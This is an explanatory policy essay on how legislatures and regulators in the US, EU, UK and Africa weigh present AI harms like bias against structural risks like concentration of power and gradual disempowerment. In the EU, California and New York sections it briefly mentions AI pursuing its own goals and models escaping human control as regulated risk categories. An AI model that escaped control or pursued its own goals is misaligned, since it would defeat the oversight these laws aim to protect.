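Many US states have set up committees to study AI before legislating. Migineishvili and colleagues analysed the reports that 18 of them had published and compared the risks discussed in them with those discussed in research on how people and computers interact.

| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
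| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Power centralization | 41% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

The committees gave much attention to unequal performance, a problem that developers can measure and reduce, and little to power or human agency. Critics of the focus on bias would expect roughly this, but two results do not fit. The committees discussed jobs about as often as researchers did, and none of them discussed AI pursuing its own goals, which could cause a sudden catastrophe. Familiarity may explain the pattern better than salience does, because states already deal with discrimination and unemployment.

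There were 18 reports, so 16% is three states, and the difference for power centralization was not statistically significant. Who spoke to the committees may also matter. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, looked for a similar division in Africa. They read 35 speeches and statements issued by ten governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with national AI strategies. They distinguished "proximate" safety, which covers present problems such as disinformation, biased software and surveillance, from "structural" safety, which covers the concentration of power, weaker democratic accountability and advanced AI with harmful goals.

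Every government presented AI as a route to development. When they discussed safety, they focused on proximate problems and largely left out structural ones. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that proximate risks have identifiable victims, create political pressure and fit existing regulation. They also describe a "catch-up imperative", in which governments in a hurry to develop can come to see caution as an obstacle.

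The result depends partly on where Iluobe and Selvan draw the line between the two categories. They count job losses as proximate, although losing paid work is an early step in gradual disempowerment. Kenya's strategy discusses job losses, "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms, so it covers structural questions more than the overall finding suggests. Iluobe and Selvan assign grades such as "high" and "medium" without counting passages, which makes the grades hard to check.

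The African evidence weakens the case for crowding out as a general explanation. The reasons Iluobe and Selvan give for the neglect of structural risks do not involve successful repairs. If the same reasons apply in Washington or Brussels, structural risks would be rare on those agendas too, regardless of how well companies had fixed their products.

### The EU's list of systemic risks

Successive drafts of a document can show what officials removed and when. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July 2025. Each version listed risks that these companies must always assess.

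| Version | Risks that companies must assess |
|---|---|
| First draft | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft | The same, without automated AI research as a separate item |
| Third draft and final Code | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

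The list therefore shrank from six risks to four. Automated research is still in the final Code, which mentions AI that creates or improves other AI as one way of losing control. Discrimination moved to a longer set of examples that companies should consider when they look for further systemic risks. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that this made important protections optional.

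The legal argument for a short list is that, under the Act's definition, systemic risk covers only dangers specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple hiring program can discriminate as badly as an advanced chatbot, so discrimination fits the definition poorly. Companies had also complained that the early drafts went beyond the Act.

The final Code names concentration of power, which was never on the required list, among the further examples, alongside risks to democratic processes and economic security. A company must consider these further risks, but it makes the first judgment about whether its model poses one. The Code also describes features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. One is speed, which favours sudden harms. Another is that the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, which could cover gradual disempowerment.

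Discrimination, which companies can measure and partly repair, lost its place, while the risks that kept theirs were mostly possible catastrophes. This does not fit the simple account in which salient harms crowd out diffuse ones. If anything, it resembles the fear in 2023 that extreme risks would displace present harms, although the Act's definition gave the drafters a reason unrelated to limited attention.

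### The UK institute's new name

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and prevent surprises from rapid progress in AI. The institute's original plan covered misuse, loss of control and "societal impacts", which included biased outputs and manipulation but also effects on democracy and trust in institutions.

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of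 AI.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. That was partly true, since much of its work was already on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Some of its wider work also continued. The institute included human influence and "societal resilience" in its May 2025 research agenda, and that December it reported figures on how many people used AI for emotional support. The new name did not remove concentration of power or the tax base from its agenda, because neither had been a main subject before the change.

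As in the EU, bias was the topic most explicitly dropped. The British government did not argue that companies had solved the problem, so this was not the kind of crowding out critics describe. The announcement came days after Britain declined to sign an international declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, where the US vice-president had attacked heavy regulation. Critics suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington. The government's explanation was that the institute should concentrate on the gravest dangers, which is also a reasonable use of a limited budget.

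### State laws on chatbots and catastrophes

In 2025, California's legislature passed bills on both the most advanced AI models and companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, SB 53, on September 29 and the second, SB 243, two weeks later. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (*OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026).

SB 243 requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the company must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. The law could reduce children's dependence on chatbots, but it does not address who owns the chatbots or how much power the owners have.

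SB 53, the transparency law that Anthropic endorsed, makes the largest developers follow the safety frameworks they publish. They must report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The law's definition of catastrophic risk centres on weapons, serious crimes by AI acting without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. The harm must come from a single incident, so a slow loss of influence would not qualify, however large.

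SB 53 shows that a law about catastrophes can also include a structural measure, in this case one that touches on concentration of power. The law sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give universities and smaller organisations an alternative to renting machines from the largest technology companies. The measure depends on funding from the legislature, and even a well-funded cluster would be small next to the companies' own data centres.

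The two laws are good evidence that present harms and extreme risks do not always compete for a place on the agenda. They are weaker evidence about diffuse risks, since both deal mainly with discrete events that have identifiable victims. The legislature also took up structural questions in the same session. Newsom signed a law against collusion through shared pricing algorithms but vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Because the legislature had passed SB 7, the bill did not fail for lack of agenda space.

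New York similarly adopted rules for companion chatbots in its 2025 budget, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the act requires large developers to describe in detail how they will test for catastrophic risk from misuse or loss of control, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These requirements do not cover concentration of power. The final version also created a permanent office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and legislators could later give it authority over broader subjects.

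### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which was law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The companies had signed the White House Accord two months earlier, but that voluntary promise had not stopped legislators from drafting binding rules.

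| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Bearing on structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Little beyond the shared power to block models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Could restrain a race between companies, but also favour those that can afford approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could slow the race and give institutions time to adapt |

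None of the measures that Transformer describes would limit a company's size, tax its profits or protect workers. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing structural risk, because a limit on the growth of capabilities would bind every company and so ease the pressure to move first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had this kind of remedy in mind when they argued that individual restraint was not enough. But most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, and slower progress would not determine who owns the resulting systems.

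All three proposals would also give the federal government more power. A regulator that can block a model might stop a company from gaining a dangerous lead, but an administration could use the same authority to favour its allies. Someone worried about concentration of power would want to know who appoints the regulator and which courts can overrule it.

Hung and colleagues found that several federal measures took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. A company can fix a chatbot in a week, so the faults that prompted a bill will often be gone by the time legislators vote on it. A bill based on a general power to inspect companies should survive such fixes better than one based on a particular fault.

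### Why incident records miss slow change

The reporting duties in California and New York will give officials more evidence about AI failures, but only about failures that occur as distinct events. Public records have the same bias. An entry in the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, lists a date, the system's developer, the organisation that used it and the people harmed. Most entries are based on news reports, as are those in a similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

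Each step of this process is likely to miss slow change. Suppose 1,000 companies in a region each have 100 employees, and over five years each replaces 20 of them with AI. The region loses 20,000 jobs, and its workers lose much of their bargaining power. No single company did anything remarkable, so reporters may never write about it. If they do, an editor at the database would have to choose a date, a responsible system and a victim from thousands of ordinary business decisions. If a chatbot gave one teenager dangerous advice, the editor could fill in all three the same week.

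A count of incidents is therefore weak evidence of the relative size of the two problems. It can also rise because journalists take more interest in AI or because a new law requires reports, even if the technology is no more dangerous. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a working paper with no data of its own, argues that regulation can also push harm from a closely watched area into one that nobody monitors. The official record would then improve while the harm continued elsewhere.

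It is less certain how much these records influence governments. Schiff found that the federal strategy papers hardly mentioned the AI Incident Database, but the database opened only at the very end of the study period. If legislators come to rely on such databases, they will see many chatbot failures and almost nothing about bargaining power.

Governments already have better ways to track slow change than incident reports. Statistics offices publish labour's share of national income, and tax authorities know how much revenue comes from wages. Many things besides AI affect these figures, so they can't show what is responsible for a change as an incident report can for a specific harm. But a legislature could require an annual hearing on them, so that it would discuss the subject even without a scandal.
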